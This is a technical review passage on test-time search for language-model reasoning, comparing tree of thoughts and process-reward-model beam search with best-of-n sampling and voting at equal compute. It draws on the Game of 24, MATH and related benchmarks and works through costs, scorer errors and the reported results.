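Take the puzzle 4, 9, 10, 13. The judgments below are invented, and "sure" counts 20 points, "likely" 1 and "impossible" 0.

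| First step | Numbers left | Three judgments | Score | Can it reach 24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure, sure, sure | 60 | yes |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure, likely, sure | 41 | yes |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | likely, likely, sure | 22 | yes |
| 10 + 13 = 23 | 4, 9, 23 | likely, likely, likely | 3 | no |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | likely, likely, impossible | 2 | no |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | likely, impossible, impossible | 1 | no |
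| 4 × 13 = 52 | 9, 10, 52 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0 | no |
| 9 × 10 = 90 | 4, 13, 90 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0 | no |

The program drops the last three rows. Two of the remaining five are dead ends, but they just waste compute. The search would fail on this puzzle in the first round only if the evaluator ranked all three good steps below five bad ones.

In the second round, the model proposes steps from each partial solution the search kept. From 4, 4 and 10, it might propose 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, or 4 × 4 = 16, which leaves 10 and 16. Both pairs are easy to judge because two numbers can produce at most six results. The third equation is 4 × 6 = 24, and the model then combines the three equations into (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24.

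The pair 4 and 6 also turns up on the second branch, where 13 − 9 = 4 follows 10 − 4 = 6. The tree treats the two routes as different partial solutions, so they can take up two of the five places. Sharon points out that duplicate detection, a standard tool of classical search, could apply wherever a program can recover the underlying position, which is easy here.

Most of the work is judging. If every reply lists eight steps, the first two rounds take 6 proposals and 144 judgments.

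### The original result and its price

Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the 100 puzzles and compared tree of thoughts with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes the three equations in a single response.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Majority vote over 100 chains | 9% |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree of thoughts, keeping one partial solution | 45% |
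| Tree of thoughts, keeping five | 74% |

About 60% of the chains made 24 unreachable with their first equation, as a chain that opened with 9 × 10 = 90 would in the example. Such early mistakes favor search, especially because they are visible right away.

"Best of 100" here means coverage, so sampling would score 49% with a perfect way of picking the answer. The tree scored higher, but Yao and colleagues put its cost at $0.74 per puzzle, against $0.47 for the 100 chains.

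At GPT-4's rates, 6,700 generated tokens and 2,200 prompt tokens do cost $0.47, but the 5,500 generated and 1,400 prompt tokens listed for the tree would cost only $0.37, not $0.74. About 13,700 prompt tokens would bring the total to $0.74, so the 1,400 probably has a misplaced decimal point. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) gives 19,200 total tokens for the method, which is the sum of 5,500 and 13,700.

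For $0.74 a user could buy about 157 chains instead of 100. Let *q* be the chance that 100 chains all fail on a given puzzle. Since coverage with 100 chains was 49%, *q* averages 0.51 over the set. The chance that 157 chains all fail is *q* to the power 1.57. Because that curve bends upward, its average over the puzzles is at least 0.51^1.57, or 0.35. Coverage with 157 chains is therefore at most 65%, ignoring sampling error in the measured 49%. The tree stays ahead by at least nine points at equal spending, although nine puzzles out of 100 is not a wide margin for a single run.

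Other measures shift the comparison in both directions. The tree generates as many tokens as 82 chains, but its total token count matches that of 216 chains. The same calculation gives a ceiling of 77% for 216 chains, so the tree's lead is no longer certain.

### The re-test at equal budgets

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same 100 puzzles with a later version of GPT-4 and with GPT-3.5. They also swapped parts of the search in and out. These are the results from their appendix:

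| Proposer | Evaluator | Top answer correct | Any answer correct | Share of all answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, three judgments | 74% | 76% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, one judgment | 73% | 75% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 68% | 72% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | random choice | 0% | 4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 30% | 38% | 15.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 25% | 35% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4, 100 chains | none | 17% | 56% | 7.6% |
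| GPT-3.5, 100 chains | none | 4% | 46% | 2.5% |

The paper labels the first column of results "Top1" but does not define it. Top1 is presumably the majority vote for the chains and the highest-ranked answer for the trees. The second column is coverage, measured over 100 answers for the chains and over the few answers that survive to the end for the trees.

With GPT-4, tree of thoughts clearly outperformed voting, scoring 74% against 17%. Wang and colleagues say that this holds after accounting for the budget, in calls or in tokens, because voting levels off early and more samples would not close the gap. They add that the tree needs a large budget before it returns any answer.

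The GPT-3.5 result is less clear than their summary suggests. They write that the tree lagged well behind majority voting with this model, and they recommend voting for models weaker than GPT-4. But in the appendix, the tree's top answer was right on 25% of puzzles and the chains' on only 4%. The tree trails only on coverage, with 35% to the chains' 46%. The main-text claim therefore probably compares the tree with the chains' coverage, which voting can't achieve.

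### Whether voting is a fair opponent

Majority voting is a poor fit for the Game of 24 because a single GPT-4 chain succeeds only 4% to 8% of the time, and correct answers can take different forms. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, both (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) and (9 − (13 − 10)) × 4 are correct, but a vote over written expressions counts them as different answers. Doing the arithmetic to merge them would already show that they are correct, so the vote would be unnecessary.

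That program is the obvious baseline, since checking an answer takes a few lines of code and no model. With GPT-4, replacing voting with the checker raises the chains' accuracy from 17% to 56%, which is their coverage. For a fair comparison, the tree's final answers should be checked too, which raises its accuracy from 74% to 76%. The tree then leads by about 20 points, so most of its lead over voting comes from the weakness of voting on this puzzle.

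Those 20 points are harder to interpret once cost is considered. Wang and colleagues spent $1.60 per puzzle on the GPT-4 tree, more than twice the price in *Tree of Thoughts*. If a chain still costs $0.0047, $1.60 buys 340 chains, which could cover at most 94% of the puzzles, so the more expensive tree might lose at equal spending. The cheaper version, with GPT-3.5 as evaluator, cost about $0.34 per puzzle, which buys roughly 71 chains. Its top answer was right on 68% of the puzzles, more than the 56% that even 100 chains could cover. This is the strongest evidence in favor of the tree for GPT-4 as it was in 2023.

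The result reversed on newer models. Potamitis and Arora (2025), in *Are Retrials All You Need?*, gave tree of thoughts and chain-of-thought prompting an exact checker and the same budget in dollars. Each method tried all 100 puzzles, then retried the unsolved ones from scratch until it had solved everything or spent the money. With GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024, chain-of-thought prompting solved 94%. At a temperature of 1.0, it solved all 100 puzzles on half the budget. It was also more cost-efficient than tree of thoughts with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The size of the gap is hard to state because the paper shows the tree's scores only as curves. The tree solved more puzzles in the first few rounds of retries, but each of its rounds cost far more.

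A rough calculation makes the reversal plausible. *MDToC* (2025), which proposes a different prompting method, reports that GPT-4o-mini solves 3% of puzzles with one chain of thought and 56% with tree of thoughts. If every puzzle had a 3% chance of being solved per chain, sampling up to 92 chains per puzzle would solve 94% of them. Sampling stops once a puzzle is solved, so the average would be only about 31 chains. At GPT-4o-mini's prices, a tree with the token counts from the original experiment costs as much as 123 chains, and it has to run in full on every puzzle. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, which raises the number of chains needed, so the calculation gives only the direction of the difference, not its size.

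Temperature probably also matters. When Potamitis and Arora raised it, chain-of-thought success increased at every setting they tried. Retrying works better when the attempts vary, as long as a checker discards the bad ones. So the chains that Yao and colleagues sampled may not have been the best GPT-4 could produce for retrying.

### What the proposer and the evaluator contribute

When the re-test used a random evaluator to choose which partial solutions to keep, none of the top answers was correct and only 0.8% of all answers were. A plain GPT-4 chain did better, at 7.6%. The propose prompt lists many legal steps, most of them useless, while a chain follows the step to which the model assigns the highest probability. Branching without judgment therefore made results worse, and the evaluator accounts for the whole increase from 0.8% to 40%.

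The evaluator does not have to be very good, however. Using GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 as the evaluator lowered the accuracy of the top answer from 74% to 68%, or from 76% to 72% if any surviving answer counts, and cut the total cost to about a fifth. If both runs used the same number of tokens, the difference in cost implies that evaluation made up 82% to 85% of the cost of the GPT-4 tree. Wei and colleagues associated robust gains with an evaluation share of 20–30%.

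Asking for one judgment instead of three lowered the accuracy of the top answer from 74% to 73%, a difference of one puzzle. The share of all answers that were correct fell somewhat more, from 40% to 35.2%. Wang and colleagues describe the drop as significant, but it is small enough that anyone short of compute could reasonably start by cutting the two extra judgments.

The proposer matters more than the evaluator. With GPT-3.5 proposing steps and GPT-4 judging them, the top answer was right only 30% of the time, and at least one answer was right 38% of the time. Yao and colleagues had found a 31% success rate with the same pairing and 64% with GPT-4 proposing and GPT-3.5 judging. An evaluator can only choose among the proposed steps, so it cannot help if none of them leads to 24.

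Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, found the same imbalance in open models. They paired Llama-3 proposers of 8 and 70 billion parameters with evaluators of three sizes and measured the average share of correct answers:

| Proposer | One chain of thought | Tree, 2B evaluator | Tree, 8B evaluator | Tree, 70B evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
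| 70B | 10.4% | 10.8% | 33.4% | 33.8% |

With the small proposer, tree search didn't help with any evaluator. With the large proposer, tree search using the smallest evaluator matched a single chain, the 8B evaluator tripled the score, and going from 8B to 70B added almost nothing. So the evaluator has to be good enough, but beyond that point making it larger helps little. Chen and colleagues recommend a large proposer with a small evaluator, which is consistent with the GPT-3.5 costs. They did not give trees and chains equal compute.

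They also found where the proposer struggles. In each of the first two rounds, fewer than a quarter of the steps proposed by each of the three generators they examined could still lead to 24. By the third equation, even an 8B model got 78% right. The small models then struggled again to merge the three equations into one expression, often copying the examples from the prompt instead.

The best number of partial solutions to keep is less settled. In the re-test, keeping one gave 65%, keeping three gave 77%, and keeping five gave 74%. The original experiment got only 45% when keeping one, so these figures can vary considerably between model versions or runs.

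Azarmehr and colleagues give a theoretical reason to search narrowly. They study how a program that can resume generation from any earlier partial solution can finish in as few steps as possible. If the expected number of steps remaining from each partial solution is known, the best strategy keeps only one partial solution. It samples next steps from there until one of them is better, moves to that one and never returns. In their example, each step has an even chance of being right, and a solution can't recover from a wrong step. A solution of *n* steps then takes 2*n* generated steps on average, while independent chains need a number that grows like 2ⁿ. A ten-step solution therefore takes 20 generated steps on average with the best strategy, compared with roughly a thousand complete chains with independent sampling.

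A prompted model does not have those numbers. Keeping several partial solutions protects against its mistakes, and how many are worth keeping depends on how often it errs. On the Game of 24, a more cautious variant of the narrow search solved 81% of puzzles with 15,300 tokens per puzzle, while tree of thoughts solved 74% with 19,200. The 81% is the better of two runs, and the 74% matches the score published in 2023. The experiment compares two searches, so it adds no evidence on how search compares with sampling.

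### Judging answers outside the puzzle

GPT-4 was much worse at spotting its own mistakes in other tasks. Wang and colleagues gave it five sets of questions and asked it, yes or no, whether each of its finished answers was correct. TheoremQA contains university-level problems, HotpotQA contains questions that combine several facts, and CSQA tests everyday common sense. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the score of an evaluator that always says yes.

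| Dataset | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Overall accuracy | Always saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 99.2% | 15.6% | 93.7% | 93% |
| MATH | 91.1% | 46.1% | 70.7% | 55% |
| TheoremQA | 94.5% | 23.2% | 54.7% | 44% |
| HotpotQA | 99.4% | 2.9% | 67.5% | 67% |
| CSQA | 98.7% | 6.0% | 90.1% | 91% |

The overall figures look good on GSM8K and CSQA only because most of the answers there were correct. GPT-4 approved 84% of its own wrong answers on GSM8K and 97% on HotpotQA. A search that relied on such an evaluator would prune few wrong answers.

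Changing the form of the question did not fix this. On MATH, asking for a score from 1 to 10 caught 14.9% of wrong answers and asking for a probability caught 11.5%, both far below the 46.1% caught by asking for a yes or no. In a separate check on 160 answers written by GPT-3.5, letting GPT-4 reason before judging raised its accuracy only from 78.75% to 79.4%. Its judgments were also noisier on harder problems, where search has the most room to improve on sampling.

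The Game of 24 avoids these difficulties because the evaluator needs only the leftover numbers. It can judge 4, 4 and 10 by trying a few calculations, without considering how they arose. In a word problem, the partial solution is prose, and the evaluator has to check "48 cookies" against the question about Beth's batches to detect the error. If it misinterprets the question the same way the generator did, it will approve the error.

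The puzzle also has a small search space. Counting ordered pairs of numbers, there are 48 possible first equations, 24 second ones and 8 third ones, or 9,216 sequences in all. A conventional program can check them all almost instantly, and Chen and colleagues used one to list every solution. Only two equations remain after the first, so an evaluator that looks two equations ahead covers the rest of the game. Nobody needs a language model for this task, so the useful question is whether the gain carries over to other tasks.

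### Results on other tasks

Tree of thoughts gained little where a chain of thought already did well. Using it with GPT-4, Yao and colleagues raised accuracy from 86% to 90% on GSM8K and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts. Each test used 100 questions, and the chain-of-thought baseline sampled only one answer per question. Majority voting might well have closed the four-point gap for less money.

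The improvement was large on 5×5 crosswords. Tree search filled in 60% of the words correctly and solved 4 of 20 puzzles, while single chains got 15.6% of the words and solved 1% of the puzzles. Crosswords resemble the Game of 24 in that the evaluator can check whether any word still fits the letters on the board. But the evaluator also made harmful errors, such as treating "agend", an obsolete word, as a misspelling of "agenda", which would lead the search to prune a correct grid. Without pruning, the search did worse overall but found four correct grids, three of which the full method had missed. The published comparison doesn't include a score for independent sampling with the same compute.

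Chen and colleagues measured a rise from 40% to 52% with a 70B model on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which each speaker always lies or always tells the truth. They again did not match compute. *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2025) compares a single chain, a vote over five chains, tree of thoughts and Monte Carlo tree search on its test suite, *Sys2Bench*, whose eleven datasets include arithmetic, logic and trip planning. No technique was consistently best across them, according to *Stop Overthinking* (2025), a survey of efficient reasoning.

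Potamitis and Arora found that, with retries at an equal budget, chain of thought also beat tree of thoughts on code. They expect tree of thoughts to overtake it on code with a larger budget, since chain of thought had already leveled off. On HotpotQA with Llama-3.3-70B, tree of thoughts did slightly better. That result measures coverage, because the retries stopped based on the answer key, which no user would have.

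### The puzzle on newer models

Tree of thoughts still beats a single chain by a wide margin on models released after GPT-4. *MDToC* reports 88% for tree of thoughts against 9% for a single chain on GPT-4o, and 56% against 3% on GPT-4o-mini. Its figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo match those published in 2023 to the percentage point and may be copied from them. One tree uses as many tokens as dozens of chains, so these gaps are weak evidence of an advantage at equal compute, and tree of thoughts did worse in the retry experiment on GPT-4o-mini.

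Another approach is to train the model to do the search itself. *TSLM* (2026) describes a model trained on complete search trees written out as text, which it then learns to generate. The model solved every Game of 24 puzzle in its test, against 17% for the baseline. On a navigation task in a 20 × 20 grid, larger than any it had trained on, it scored 91.5%, while tree of thoughts scored 42.7%.

Models trained to write long chains of reasoning do far better on the puzzle in one attempt than GPT-4 did, but the harder games still defeated many of them in 2025. *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025) gives OpenAI's o1 73% on an easier set of games and 27% on a harder one. Its arithmetic was sound, and it usually failed by concluding that no solution existed. *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025) has later models on an easier and a harder set:

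| Model | Easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 65% |
| o3 | 85% | 22% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 62% | 32% |

These games may differ from the 100 puzzles that the tree-of-thoughts papers share, so Gemini's 65% and the 74% for GPT-4 with tree search are not directly comparable. The models are also at least a year old, and 2026 models may exceed these scores without tree search.

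## Beam search with a trained step scorer

GPT-4 accepted most of its own wrong answers on GSM8K and MATH, so a search over written solutions probably needs a better evaluator than a prompted model. Several groups have trained one, usually a process reward model (PRM), and run beam search with it on mathematics problems. In some experiments beam search matches best-of-n with a fraction of the samples, but in others it does worse than best-of-n with the same scorer.

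### Training the scorer from rollouts

Snell and colleagues first trained a PRM on the 800,000 step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected from people. This PRM was easy to exploit, even with plain best-of-n. Snell and colleagues suspect that the labels did not carry over to their own generator, Google's PaLM 2-S*, because the labeled solutions were written by GPT-4.

They therefore made labels from the generator's outputs. For each of about 12,000 training questions from MATH, PaLM 2-S* generated 16 solutions with one step per line. It then generated 16 rollouts from the end of each step, and the label for that step was the share of rollouts that reached the right answer. If 4 of 16 rollouts from "4 × 2 = 8 dozen" reach the right answer, 6 cookies each, the label is 0.25.

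The PRM is a copy of the same base model, fine-tuned to output a number ŷ between 0 and 1 after each step. Training minimizes

−(y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ))

where *y* is the label. For a single step the minimum is at ŷ = y, so the PRM learns to predict how often the generator succeeds from that point. The labels are rough. For a step with a true value of 0.5, an estimate from 16 rollouts has a standard error of 0.125. They are also expensive: if solutions average ten steps, the method needs 2,560 rollouts per question, or about 30 million in all. Comparisons of search with sampling leave this out because they count only the compute spent on answering.

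### From step scores to one answer

Snell and colleagues use a beam search that keeps the best *N/M* of *N* candidates in each round and generates *M* continuations from each one kept. With *N* = 16 and *M* = 4, each round keeps four candidates and drops twelve. The search stops when the solutions are complete or after 40 rounds.

The search ends with *N* finished solutions, each with a score for every step. Snell and colleagues tried scoring each solution by the minimum of its step scores, their product, or the last one, and the last one worked best. Lightman and colleagues had multiplied the step scores. Snell and colleagues attribute the difference to their own labels, which are fractions rather than right-or-wrong judgments.

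They then add up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and return the answer with the largest total, a rule they call best-of-N weighted. In the five-sample cookie example, the answer 3 gets 0.58 + 0.55 = 1.13, against 0.83 for 5 and 0.71 for 6. The weighted rule returns 3, plain best-of-N returns 5, and both answers are wrong. On MATH, though, the weighted rule did better than plain best-of-N.

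Using only the last score treats the PRM like an outcome reward model (ORM). Used this way, the PRM still beat an ORM trained from the same base model, and the gap grew with the number of samples. Snell and colleagues suggest that training a model to score steps may also help it judge whole solutions.

### Beam search leads early and falls behind

The main experiment used the 500 test questions from MATH and budgets of up to 256 generations. A generation is one complete answer in best-of-n, or one of the *N* candidates in beam search. Every method used the same PRM and the same weighted rule for choosing the final answer, so the comparison isolates the effect of search.

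At small budgets, beam search was the most accurate method. Its gains shrank as the budget grew, and at the largest budgets it was less accurate than best-of-n. This held for both versions tested, one with *M* fixed at 4 and one with *M* equal to the square root of *N*.

Snell and colleagues also tested lookahead search. Before scoring a candidate, the generator extends it by up to *k* further steps at temperature zero, and the PRM's score at the end of the extension becomes the candidate's score. Seeing where a step leads should make pruning more accurate. But each candidate now takes up to *k* + 1 steps per round, so Snell and colleagues count *N* × (*k* + 1) generations. This count is slightly too high because an extension stops early if the solution ends. With *k* = 3, a budget of 256 generations allows only 64 candidates. At equal budgets, lookahead generally did worse than the other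 methods, so the better scores did not make up for having fewer candidates.

The compute count for every method that uses the process reward model (PRM) is doubled to cover scoring, since the PRM is the same size as the generator. For beam search, doubling is enough only if the PRM uses a cache. Without one, beam search's lead at small budgets would shrink.

### Search exploits the scorer's mistakes

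Snell and colleagues attribute the decline at large budgets to search exploiting errors in the PRM. Some beam searches produced solutions padded with repetitive steps, and others produced solutions of only one or two steps. The PRM scored both kinds highly, so the search favored them.

Beam search can also multiply a single scoring error. With *N* = 256 and *M* = 4, the descendants of one overrated first step can quadruple each round and fill all 256 places after four rounds. The weighted rule then adds up the scores of 256 solutions that all begin with that step. In best-of-256, an overrated solution contributes only one score, which the other 255 can outweigh.

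Easy questions suffer most. Snell and colleagues estimated how often PaLM 2-S* solved each question from 2,048 samples and sorted the questions into five bins of about 100. They then compared beam search (*M* = 4) with weighted best-of-n at 4, 16, 64 and 256 generations:

| Difficulty | What happened as the budget grew |
|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 (easiest) | Beam search got worse; best-of-n did not |
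| Levels 3 and 4 | Beam search beat best-of-n consistently |
| Level 5 (hardest) | No method made meaningful progress |

On easy questions most samples are already right, so search can improve little, and scorer errors can still lead it to wrong answers. On the middle levels correct solutions are rare, and steering the generator toward them helps. At level 5 the generator may produce almost no correct solutions to steer toward. Two other PaLM 2 models showed broadly similar patterns. With about 100 questions in each bin, differences of a few points could be noise.

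### Where the fourfold saving comes from

In the abstract of their August 2024 paper, Snell and colleagues report an efficiency gain of more than 4× over best-of-n. In the search experiments, this gain comes from a strategy that uses either best-of-n or beam search for each difficulty level and budget, depending on which did better on held-out questions. Later papers and blog posts often attribute such gains to search, but this one is not a result for beam search alone.

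Even this mixed strategy only "nearly" outperforms best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example with 16 generations against 64. A separate method, in which a fine-tuned model revises its own answers, did outperform best-of-n with a quarter of the compute.

The saving also leaves out the compute needed to estimate each question's difficulty, which takes 2,048 samples per question, 32 times the budget of best-of-64. Snell and colleagues acknowledge the omission and suggest training a model to predict difficulty from the question alone. They also tested a version that needs no answer key because it uses the PRM's average score on the 2,048 samples instead of the true success rate. It kept the gains at small budgets and lost some of them at large ones.

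### Sharing the budget by score

Beam search gives each survivor the same number of continuations, whether it barely made the cut or scored far above the rest. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, proposed REBASE, short for reward balanced search, which shares out continuations according to the scores. Partial solution *j*, with score *R_j*, receives

W_j = Round(B × exp(R_j / T) / Σ_k exp(R_k / T))

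continuations. *B* is the number of solutions still unfinished, the sum runs over all partial solutions at the same depth, and *T* controls how sharply the method favors high scores. Wu and colleagues set *T* to 0.1, so a lead of 0.1 in score earns about 2.7 times as many continuations.

If REBASE has 16 continuations to divide among three partial solutions with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, it gives them 11, 4 and 1. If the scores are 0.92, 0.40 and 0.05, as for the three first steps in the cookie problem, the first gets all 16. The larger the gaps between the PRM's scores, the more REBASE concentrates its continuations on the highest-scoring partial solutions. Like beam search, it scores steps directly and needs no rollouts while it runs.

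Wu and colleagues tested four generators on the same 500 MATH questions, using a 34-billion-parameter PRM for each. The table gives accuracy when each method produced the same number of solutions. Weighted voting is the same rule as best-of-N weighted.

| Generator | Solutions | Majority voting | Best-of-n | Weighted voting | REBASE with weighted voting | Extra FLOPs for REBASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
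| Mistral-7B | 32 | 36.1% | 40.3% | 39.7% | 45.0% | 25% |
| Llemma-7B | 32 | 41.0% | 41.7% | 43.5% | 46.8% | 18% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 35.4% | 39.7% | 39.5% | 43.7% | 41% |
| Llemma-34B | 8 | 39.9% | 40.4% | 41.0% | 42.9% | 16% |

REBASE keeps its lead even when its extra FLOPs are counted. With Llemma-7B, it reached 46.8% accuracy using 32 solutions and 1.48 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, while weighted voting over 256 independent samples reached 45.5% using 10.0 × 10¹⁴. In Wu and colleagues' plots of error against FLOPs, REBASE was the best method at every budget. Monte Carlo tree search did worse than independent sampling at every budget, and it often left solutions unfinished, leaving fewer answers to vote on.

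Those FLOPs apparently exclude the PRM. Majority voting, which uses no PRM, is listed with exactly the same FLOPs as best-of-n, in which a 34B PRM scores every solution. The PRM uses almost five times as many FLOPs per token as a 7B generator, so the omission is large. If the PRM processes each token once, the total is about 8.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs for the 32 REBASE solutions and 58.6 × 10¹⁴ for the 256 scored samples. If it instead reprocesses each solution from the beginning at each of ten steps, the REBASE total rises to about 41 × 10¹⁴, which is still less than the total for the scored samples.

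Majority voting over 256 samples is harder for REBASE to beat at equal compute, because it needs no scorer and uses only 10.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. But weighted voting consistently beat majority voting in these experiments, so 256 plain votes would probably score below 45.5%. With a caching scorer, then, REBASE keeps its lead at roughly equal total compute. Without one, REBASE uses as much compute as about a thousand plain votes. Wu and colleagues prove that voting accuracy levels off at a limit set by the generator. It is unknown whether that limit is above 46.8% for Llemma-7B, but judging by the curves, it seems unlikely.

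REBASE helped mostly on hard problems. On MATH, it was about equal to sampling at difficulty levels 1 and 2 and clearly ahead at levels 3 to 5. On the easier GSM8K, the best REBASE result beat the best sampling result by only 0.2 to 1.7 points. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, REBASE raised the pass rate from 63% to 69.6% with 8 samples and from 79% to 81.4% with 64, using up to 9% more FLOPs.

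The final scoring rule matters much less with REBASE than with independent sampling. For Llemma-7B, weighting the votes added 2.5 points to independent sampling but only 0.7 to REBASE. REBASE has already used the PRM's information during the search, and most of the surviving solutions have similar scores.

### A reproduction with open models

PaLM 2-S* is a closed model, and nobody outside Google could rerun the original code. In December 2024, Hugging Face published a reproduction by Beeching, Tunstall and Rush, *Scaling test-time compute with open models*. Their main generator was Llama 3.2 1B, and they tested 1 to 256 generations on MATH-500 with five random seeds.

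Beam search did better than in the original. With 4 generations it matched best-of-16, and with 16 it matched best-of-256. The second comparison exaggerates its advantage, because best-of-n was starting to level off at 256, where even a small gain in accuracy requires many more samples.

The results look more like those of Snell and colleagues when broken down by difficulty. Beam search gained on levels 3 to 5. On easy problems, it tended to lose to best-of-n, especially at large budgets, and sometimes even to majority voting. The Hugging Face team inspected the search trees and found that when one step got a high score, the whole tree collapsed onto that line of reasoning.

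Diverse verifier tree search (DVTS) prevents a step that the scorer overrates from taking over the whole search. It splits a budget of *N* candidates per step into *N/M* separate trees, each of which samples *M* candidates and keeps only the best one. With *N* = 16 and *M* = 4, it runs four independent searches with four candidates each. Beam search remained better at small budgets, which allow only a few trees, and DVTS was better at large ones, with most of the improvement on easy and medium problems.

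The team also lost several days to formatting bugs, which can easily make a search fail even when the method is sound. The standard Llama 3 chat template strips line breaks from the end of a message. The search relied on those line breaks to separate steps, so the model produced odd text whenever it resumed a partial solution. Best-of-n would not have had this problem because it doesn't resume partial solutions.

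### How the winner changes with scorer and generator

The experiments so far each used one scorer. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested seven open PRMs with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and generators with 0.5 to 72 billion. They compared best-of-n, beam search and DVTS at budgets of 4 to 256 on MATH-500 and the harder AIME24 competition.

The choice of PRM could reverse the result. Best-of-n usually beat search with Math-Shepherd and the two RLHFlow PRMs, but search did better with the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math PRMs. For Llama-3.1-8B, searching with the weaker PRMs was worse than majority voting, which needs no scorer.

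Liu and colleagues blame the mismatch between the generator being searched and the models whose solutions trained the PRM. A search can get stuck on a bad path because it uses the mismatched PRM at every step, whereas best-of-n uses it only once per solution. The base model and label quality may also matter. Another language model had filtered mislabeled steps out of the training data for the Qwen2.5-Math PRMs.

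Search did better than best-of-n with small Qwen2.5 models and worse with large ones. The best method also depended on problem difficulty. Liu and colleagues call a problem easy if the generator's success rate on it is above 50%, medium if it is from 10% to 50%, and hard if it is below 10%.

| Generator size | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7B | Best-of-n | Beam search | Beam search |
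| 7B to 32B | DVTS | DVTS | Beam search |
| 72B | Best-of-n | Best-of-n | Best-of-n |

They use fixed thresholds because dividing the questions into fifths would mislabel most of them for a strong model. Qwen2.5-72B solves 76.2% of MATH-500 problems more than 80% of the time, so even the third-hardest fifth would be easy for it. That leaves at most 119 problems below 80%, and only some of those are hard for the model, so the last cell of the table is based on little data.

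Their explanation is that large models reason well enough without a verifier choosing each step. The gains from wider beams in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* fit this, since they were largest for the weakest of the three generators and smallest for the strongest. But weaker models have more room to improve, so this pattern would appear even if search fixed errors equally well in all three.

Budgets with the same number of generations can still be unequal, because one RLHFlow PRM led to nearly twice as many tokens as the other. Its training solutions averaged 333 tokens, against 237 for the other, and Liu and colleagues think each PRM favors solutions about as long as those it was trained on. In one example, the PRM trained on shorter solutions gave high scores to short, wrong answers. Snell and colleagues had seen the same kind of failure in solutions of one or two steps.

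The result in the title comes from choosing the best method and scorer for each model, so it is weak evidence about the effect of search alone. Llama-3.2-1B reached 72.2% on MATH-500 with 512 generations, compared with 71.4% for a single answer from Llama-3.1-405B. On AIME24, the 1B model scored 10.0% and the 405B model scored 23.3%.

### Results from 2026

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) finds that search guided by raw PRM scores does not consistently beat best-of-n. With Phi-3.5-mini and a budget of 64 on MATH-500, the search scored 66.4% and best-of-n 65.8%, a difference of three problems. Adding a penalty to the search objective to curb over-optimization raised the search's accuracy to 70.2%. The modified search was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 combinations of generator, dataset and budget, and with 16 candidates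 it added only 0.27% to the running time. This suggests that plain search was not making full use of the PRM.

*GPRM* (2026) is one of the few papers to count both input and output tokens. It compares best-of-8 with a greedy search that considers eight candidates per step, using Qwen2.5-7B as the generator and averaging over six benchmarks:

| Scorer | Best-of-8 | Tokens per problem | Greedy search | Tokens per problem |
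|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the future steps | 47.8 | 140,442 | 48.6 | 152,327 |
| With the future steps | 50.0 | 162,755 | 55.0 | 261,532 |

With the ordinary scorer, search gained 0.8 points over best-of-8 and used 8% more tokens. With the full scorer, which also takes into account how a solution continues after the step being scored, search gained five points and used 61% more tokens. That is enough tokens for about 13 independent samples, so an equal-compute comparison would use best-of-13, but the published comparison stops at eight. The extra tokens presumably go to generating the continuation, much as in lookahead, whereas in best-of-8 it already exists. With R-PRM, an older scorer, search gave no benefit, scoring 49.4 with greedy search against 49.6 with best-of-8.

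Search lost by the widest margin with Dream 7B, a diffusion language model that fills in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) found that, at equal compute on GSM8K, choosing among finished answers with an ORM beat PRM-guided search by 9.95 points with 8 candidates and by 12.69 with 32. The two methods used different types of scorer, so the difference does not measure search alone. A partial text with gaps throughout may also be harder to score than the first half of an ordinary solution.

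*Beyond the Frontier* (2026) describes searches that try to undo bad pruning by keeping old partial solutions in a pool instead of discarding them. One variant ranks only a random part of the pool each time, which gives older candidates another chance. If it ranked the whole pool, a correct partial solution that once scored too low would keep ranking below the same candidates.

### Why the results disagree

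| Source | Generator | Scorer | Budget | Cost measure | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | PaLM 2-S* | PRM trained on the generator's own rollouts | Up to 256 | Generations, doubled for scoring | Beam search at small budgets, best-of-n at large ones |
| Wu and colleagues | 7B to 34B | 34B PRM | Up to 256 | FLOPs, apparently without the scorer | REBASE |
| Hugging Face | Llama 3.2 1B | PRM trained on another model's solutions | 1 to 256 | Generations | Beam search, then DVTS at large budgets |
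| Liu and colleagues | 0.5B to 72B | Seven PRMs, 1.5B to 72B | 4 to 256 | Generations | Search with small generators and good PRMs, otherwise mostly best-of-n |
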